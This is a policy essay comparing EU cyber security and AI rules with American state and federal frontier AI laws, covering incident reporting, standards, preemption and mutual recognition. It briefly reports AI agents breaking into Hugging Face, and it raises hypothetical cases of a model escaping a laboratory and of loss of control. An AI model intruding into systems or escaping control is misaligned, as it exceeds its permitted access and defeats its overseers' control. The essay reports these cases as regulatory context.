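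It is easier to agree on shared terms than on shared thresholds. The OECD has proposed shared terms for AI, along with a voluntary framework for what an incident report should contain. It defines an *AI incident* as an event where an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an *AI hazard* as one where it could plausibly lead to harm. The types of harm it lists closely match those in the AI Act.

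The escaped model that engineers deleted in time would be a hazard under these terms. Even if the EU required developers to report serious hazards and California required them to report only incidents, officials in both places would classify the event the same way. They could then compare their figures and see what California's rule left out.

California, New York and Illinois could go further by adding serious hazards to their shared definition of a critical safety incident, copying one another's wording as they did before.

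### Can one standard satisfy several laws?

A technical standard turns a general legal duty into specific steps that an auditor can check. If two regulators accept the same standard, a company can pay for one audit instead of two. The OECD describes an American example, FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services for the federal government. Once a service has passed, other agencies can rely on the result without repeating the whole assessment.

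Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, a company can have a product certified in one member state and use the certificate in all of them. However, the EU adopted the act in April 2019 and did not adopt the first certification scheme, which covers products such as chips and smart cards, until January 2024. A scheme for cloud services was still unfinished when the Commission proposed revising the act in January 2026. Governments disagreed over whether the highest level of certification should exclude suppliers subject to foreign laws, a political question that technical experts could not settle.

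Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the AI Act's standards are late too, and that this is one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once enough standards or other guidance existed, or on a final date at the latest. The adopted amendments set fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

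The amendments also call for joint standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, as Orrick explains. A company that makes AI for reading X-rays could then follow one standard to meet its duties under both the AI Act and the rules on medical devices. The Commission also proposed that the organisations that assess such products could seek approval through a single application instead of applying separately under each law.

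These joint standards should save work if they appear, but they will be harder to write because experts in medical devices and experts in AI will have to agree on one text. The standards bodies are already far behind on the AI standards alone. The new requirement also concerns high-risk systems, so it does not help developers of general-purpose models.

Critics also object that companies have too much influence over standards because they employ many of the engineers who write them. Regulators can't easily do without those engineers, but they could limit the companies' influence by setting the acceptable level of risk in law and asking standards bodies only how to measure it.

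Independent experts wrote the code of practice in under a year, which shows that a faster process is possible. However, the code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard, and companies lobbied these experts as well.

### The code of practice as a template for American filings

The code could serve as a template for most of what the American states require. It covers all the risks in their definition of catastrophic risk and calls for more detail about incidents than they do. Developers could also cite it where the state laws require them to explain how they take national and international standards into account.

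The code would work best as a source of questions for a common incident form. The form could start with what every office needs: the date, the model, what happened and whom it harmed. The code's questions about the chain of events and the root cause would follow. A developer would answer them once for the AI Office and could send the same answers to the states. New York would be a sensible place to start, because its regulator can write detailed rules without a new law.

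But developers may not want to give the states everything they give the AI Office. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a detailed analysis of what went wrong would have been useful evidence. A company's lawyers would probably advise sending California only the short description the law requires. States could encourage fuller reports by limiting how they can be used in lawsuits, but that would make it harder to punish a negligent developer.

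Writing the code itself into state laws would be riskier. The EU could later change the code, and the states would have to choose between accepting the change and having laws that no longer match the EU's version. Meta, which refused to sign the code in Europe, would also have a strong reason to fight such a law. A form that borrows the code's questions avoids both problems, and each state can keep its version when the EU changes the original.

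### Does alignment weaken the rules?

When regulators align their rules, they may settle on what the least demanding regulator will accept. This partly happened in New York. The original RAISE Act set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated a version much closer to California's law, with maximums of $1 million and $3 million. However, New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, and Illinois then followed New York.

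The risk depends on what regulators align. A common penalty or safety threshold requires at least one regulator to give up its own figure, and companies will press for the lower one. Regulators can share a form without this problem because each can add its own questions. If Illinois's regulator wanted to know whether an outside auditor had warned the developer about a problem, it could add a page that the other four offices could ignore.

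## Should one law or one authority take precedence?

Common forms and standards leave every law in force, so developers still need a rule for which law or authority takes precedence when two conflict. EU cyber security law contains several such rules, and American politicians are arguing about whether a federal AI law should displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### How NIS2 gives way to DORA

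Banks are in a sector that NIS2 covers, but they follow DORA's rules on security and incident reporting instead. NIS2 gives way only to a law that is "equivalent in effect", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the application of Article 4 (1) and (2)* (2023) explain what that means. A sector's own law must match NIS2 or go beyond it in four respects:

- *Scope*: it covers all of an organisation's operations and services, not only the critical ones.
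- *Threats*: it deals with fires, floods, power cuts and human error as well as attacks.
- *Measures*: it includes everything on NIS2's list of minimum measures, though it can be more detailed.
- *Reports*: it requires reports of the same kinds of incident, with comparable contents and deadlines, and gives the CSIRT or another national authority immediate access to them.

A law that required power companies to defend against hackers but not floods would fail this test. So would a law that let the energy regulator pass incident reports to the CSIRT once a month.

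If a sector's own law imposes security duties at least equivalent to NIS2's, NIS2's duties stop applying, along with its rules on supervision, fines and managers' liability. A bank therefore doesn't have both a cyber security authority and a financial supervisor checking the same work.

However, DORA never had to pass the test as an outside law would. The legislators wrote into both DORA and the preamble to NIS2 that DORA would take NIS2's place. The guidelines came nine months later, and the Commission set the detailed deadlines for DORA reports later still. The EU could declare the two laws equivalent before it had finished making them so because the same institutions controlled both. This is weak evidence that a regulator could do the same with a law written by another government.

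Some of NIS2 still applies to finance. Governments must include banks in their national cyber security strategies and crisis plans, and CSIRTs must cover banks too. These are mostly jobs for authorities, so they place little burden on banks.

The equivalence clause only settles the relationship between NIS2 and a sector's own law, so it doesn't address the duplication that banks complain about. A similar clause between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act would probably fail whichever law took precedence, since neither covers everything the other does. Legislators could still let evidence produced for one law count towards part of the other, as they did for the cyber security of high-risk AI systems.

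### Would one text for all 27 countries be better?

*Full harmonisation* means national governments may not add requirements to an EU law. The Cyber Resilience Act works this way for the sale of products, whereas NIS2 sets only a minimum.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to move NIS2 some way towards full harmonisation by reducing national differences in risk management. The Commission can already write detailed security requirements for any sector under NIS2, but for now national governments can add to them. The requirements will be the same across the EU only if governments give up that freedom.

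The Commission made the proposal alongside one for a new Cybersecurity Act, which would replace the 2019 act and enlarge ENISA's role. Neither proposal can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council approve it.

The new Cybersecurity Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly. The NIS2 amendments would be another directive, which governments would have to write into national law within a year. France still had no NIS2 law almost 26 months after the original deadline. If the EU adopted the amendments in mid-2027 and France missed the new deadline by as much, the harmonised rules would not apply to French hospitals until the second half of 2030.

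Full harmonisation also has a drawback even when everyone is on time. If the regular security assessments that Belgium requires turn out to prevent attacks, a ceiling on national requirements could stop other governments from copying them until the EU changed its law. French and Irish inspectors could also still interpret the same sentence differently.

### One supervisor for a model and the tools built on it

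The AI Act sets common rules and also gives some supervision to a single office. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) lists areas where national authorities keep their role, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

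The supervisor therefore depends on who built the system and where it is used:

- A frontier developer sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on its own model. The AI Office supervises it.
- A start-up sells the same kind of software, but builds it on the developer's model. A national authority supervises the start-up, while the AI Office supervises the model.
- The developer sells a tool for border guards that runs on its own model. The exception for border management leaves this to a national authority.

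This arrangement makes sense where a fault in the tool comes from the model, because one office can investigate both. But two employers who bought nearly identical hiring tools might have to complain to different authorities. If the developer bought the start-up, supervision of the start-up's tool could move to Brussels even though the software had not changed.

Ireland's delay over NIS2 shows how much depends on the choice of supervisor. The AI Office has the legal powers that Ireland's authorities lack, but its small staff may not be able to use them.

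The EU has also used a simpler remedy for machinery. SCL reports that the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission can add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules, so a maker of AI-controlled industrial robots should have one set of product rules. This avoids arguments about equivalence, but the protection depends on the Commission adding those requirements.

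### What the American deference clauses do

New York's RAISE Act contains a narrow version of the NIS2 clause. A developer can meet the state's duty to report critical safety incidents by complying with a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent" or stricter, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's regulator decides which federal laws, regulations or guidance qualify. When the developer files a federal report, it must also send New York a copy. California's law works much the same way, and Illinois also accepts a federal reporting rule.

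These clauses differ from the one in NIS2 in three important ways. They cover only incident reports, so a developer would still have to produce a safety framework and a transparency report for each state. They leave enforcement with the state. And they let each state decide which rules to accept, so New York could reject a rule that California accepts.

Such a disagreement is easy to imagine. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have required most incident reports within 15 days, as California does, while New York allows 72 hours. It also defined an incident more broadly than the states in one respect, because it didn't require anyone to have been harmed. New York's regulator would have had to decide whether a broader duty with a later deadline was "substantially equivalent", and the clause gives no obvious answer.

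So far the clauses have had little to apply to, because Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier AI. But they show that states can prepare for a federal rule without giving up their own laws in advance.

### From a ten-year freeze to a federal floor

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is a much blunter remedy. The Trump administration has wanted it since 2025. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws. The executive order did not repeal any state laws, and Cooley advises companies that they remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

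Proposals in Congress have become narrower over time.

| Proposal | Which state laws it would block | For how long | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models or systems | Ten years, later cut to five | Laws that help AI development |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of a model | Three years | Rules on the use and sale of AI; laws that aren't specific to AI |
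| FRONTIER Act, version of July 2026 | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | Rules for organisations that use AI; laws protecting children; rules on what the state buys; laws that aren't specific to AI |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Not applicable | The right to go further |

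The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025. In their June 2026 draft, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan tried to separate developing a model from using it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that many state laws don't fit that division. A state could probably still forbid companies from offering romantic chatbots to children. But if it required developers to train models to refuse such conversations, a court might call that regulating development.

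The draft's preemption would also have extended beyond frontier safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked a separate California law under which developers publish summaries of their training data. An explanatory document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

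In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which divides responsibilities by subject. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas in the table. The word "new" is confusing because the summary also names the three existing state laws as the clause's targets. Unless the final wording is clearer, courts may have to decide whether existing duties still apply.

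The narrower clause won some support. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had criticised the earlier draft, now backs the bill, according to a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start immediately and never expire.

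On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, also praises the room it leaves for states, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on the same day, with the full text to follow.

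### What did the November elections change?

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would still need four Republicans. They would also need the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. On Hashim's numbers, an override would require 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules.

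The White House wants preemption and many Democrats want binding safety rules, so each side has something to trade. The president might sign a bill that combined the two, even if he would not sign one that set a federal floor and let states go further. But the White House could prefer no binding rules at all.

Nothing will happen quickly, either. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, before the new members take their seats. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

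### The case for one regime

Supporters of preemption most often argue that it would cut costs. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The best evidence that preemption would save money is the study of American companies by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, but the effects they found were modest. New York and Illinois also add little to what California already requires.

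The Commission expected only small savings from its single-entry point, which is another reason for caution. Cost would become a better argument if 20 states passed frontier laws that really differed, but that hasn't happened.

A single text can also be clearer, as DORA was for banks' incident reports. The FRONTIER Act could close a gap too, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. The summary of the Act does not say that either must cause injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without triggering a report in California, and a federal rule of this kind might have required one.

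Preemption would create new uncertainty, though, because companies and states would argue about which laws were specific to catastrophic risk. Banks and the Commission already argue in a similar way about the boundary between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act.

The problem is also national in scale. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argue that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. States already influence developers nationally, because anyone can read a framework published for California, but they have less power to stop a dangerous model. Cooley notes that, before its law took effect, New York dropped the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk.

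Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the secretary again found such a risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. In the EU, no one has comparable authority during a cross-border cyber attack.

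This is a good reason to have a federal law but not to remove the state ones, since Congress could create the emergency power and leave California's reporting rules in place. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose roughly that.

### The case for several

CSIS describes the states as test beds for a federal law, and the history supports this. California's failed 2024 bill required the ability to shut a model down completely. This was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and the newer state bills left it out. California and New York removed audits from their bills, but Illinois kept them, and the FRONTIER Act now includes an annual audit for large developers.

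So far the states have mainly tested what legislators will accept. Nobody yet knows whether the rules make models safer. Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028, so a federal law that displaced it in 2027 would do so before it produced any results. Even if the duty takes effect, its impact will be hard to measure because the same few companies operate in every state, which leaves no easy comparison group.

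The EU has made poor use of its natural experiments. It mostly used the differences between countries under the 2016 directive to argue for NIS2. A better use of such differences would be to compare Belgian hospitals that undergo regular assessments with similar hospitals elsewhere.

Having several regimes also means that another regulator can act if one is weak, short of staff or too close to the industry. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, even though another Californian office had decided that the company didn't have to report it. A state with only one responsible office might have done nothing. Ireland's delay is the clearest European example of the risk of relying on one regulator, since customers in 26 other countries may depend on its government.

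Obernolte and Trahan have partly answered this objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive audits and incident reports and to enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Many authorities could then enforce a single set of rules, as national supervisors in the EU do with DORA.

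State enforcers would still be unable to fill gaps in the federal rules. The emergency power would also belong to the secretary of commerce alone. According to the summary, the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this power, so if the secretary refused to act, others might be unable to step in.

The FRONTIER Act would also change which companies are covered. The state laws classify a developer as large if its revenue is more than $500 million. The federal thresholds would be revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A start-up with revenue of $300 million that had spent $2 billion on AI would have to publish a safety framework under the federal law but not under the state laws. A company with revenue of $600 million that had spent only $800 million would have to publish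 one under the state laws but not under the federal law, so preemption could free it from duties it now has.

### Should the federal rules be a floor or a ceiling?

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. A floor lets a state respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Belgium has used the same freedom under NIS2.

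The drawback of a floor is that the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. A developer that sells one model everywhere can't easily make a separate version for Illinois, so if Illinois had the strictest law, its legislators would be making decisions for Texans, who can't vote for them. Congress could overrule a state that went too far, but it has passed little AI legislation and might be slow to act.

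EU cyber law uses both designs, which suggests a compromise. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a ceiling on what governments may require before a product goes on sale, but lets them make stricter rules for products that critical organisations use. The FRONTIER Act similarly stops states from regulating some duties of model developers, but leaves them free to regulate the hospitals, police forces and employers that use AI.

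The analogy is limited because a state can protect its hospitals from an unsafe router by telling them not to buy it, but controlling purchases won't protect the state from an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory elsewhere in the country. A federal law that stops states from imposing stricter duties on developers therefore removes the state power that matters most for catastrophic risks, and the federal rules need to be good enough to replace it.

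Timing matters more to this question than most of the debate suggests. ARI warns that the state laws would lose force immediately under the FRONTIER Act, while the market for the private auditors it relies on will take years to develop. The bill gives the federal government 180 days to write the main rules. That deadline may be optimistic, since the federal cyber incident rule is more than a year late and European standards bodies have repeatedly missed their AI deadlines.

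In another document, ARI argues that the government should check developers' safety itself until a private market exists, and that any preemption should be narrow and conditional. Ireland's experience offers some support for making preemption conditional. Its 2018 rules are inadequate, but they still apply because no new law has replaced them. Congress could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal one was working. Developers would have to follow both for a while, but that seems a much smaller problem than a year or two without any enforceable rules.

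### Could the EU and the United States recognise each other's rules?

Under *mutual recognition*, each jurisdiction keeps its own law and accepts compliance with the other's as compliance with its own. A developer that satisfied the AI Office would not have to prove the same thing again in California, and vice versa.

The Commission's test for NIS2 is a useful starting point because it covers scope, content, deadlines and access to reports. It gives uneven results when applied to the EU's code of practice and the three state laws.

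| What would have to match | Could the states accept compliance with the EU's rules? | Could the EU accept compliance with the states' rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Yes, the EU's threshold is lower | No, models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would drop out |
| Risks assessed | Yes, with the states' definition of catastrophe added | No, the states leave out most manipulation and harm to rights |
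| Incidents reported | Mostly, but the code doesn't list deception that causes no harm | No, the states mostly require death, injury or enormous damage |
| Deadlines | California probably; New York and Illinois often not, because the code allows up to 15 days | No, the code allows two days for disrupted infrastructure |
| Publication | No, the code sends the framework to the AI Office and the states want it public | No, the AI Office needs more detail than the public versions contain |

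CSIS similarly finds that EU law covers more models, risks and harms than any state law. California could therefore accept much of what developers prepare for the EU, but the EU would have to give up part of its own law to fully recognise California's.

The states would also have to change their laws first. Their deference clauses accept federal rules on incident reporting and don't mention foreign ones.

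Regulators would find it easier to recognise each other's evidence than each other's whole laws. Suppose American government scientists tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Office could accept the results and run its own tests only for manipulation. The developer would save time, and fewer people would handle dangerous information. But the AI Office would need to see how the scientists ran the tests, and American officials might refuse to share those details. The two sides would also need to be sure they had tested the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on.

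Deciding who judges equivalence may be harder than comparing the rules. The Commission could judge for the EU. In the US, three state regulators would each have to decide, and so would a fourth if Michigan or Massachusetts passed its bill. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, giving the Commission a single counterpart. This is an advantage of a single federal regime, although that official could also agree to weaker rules for every state at once.

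The same legislators passed DORA and NIS2, and the same court settles disputes about them. The EU and the United States share no legislature or court, and their arrangements for transferring personal data show what can go wrong. The Commission twice decided that American protections were adequate, and the EU's Court of Justice overturned both decisions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. Companies that had relied on those decisions had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

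An agreement on AI would need a plan for that situation, and for changes to either side's rules. If the EU added a new risk to its code, complying with American rules might no longer be equivalent, and someone would have to say so before the next model came out. A short agreement that covered one kind of test and expired after two years would be easier to maintain than a general promise to recognise each other's laws. Smith thinks the elections could bring closer ties with Europe, but until January 2029 any negotiations would involve a president whose government opposes international regulation of AI.
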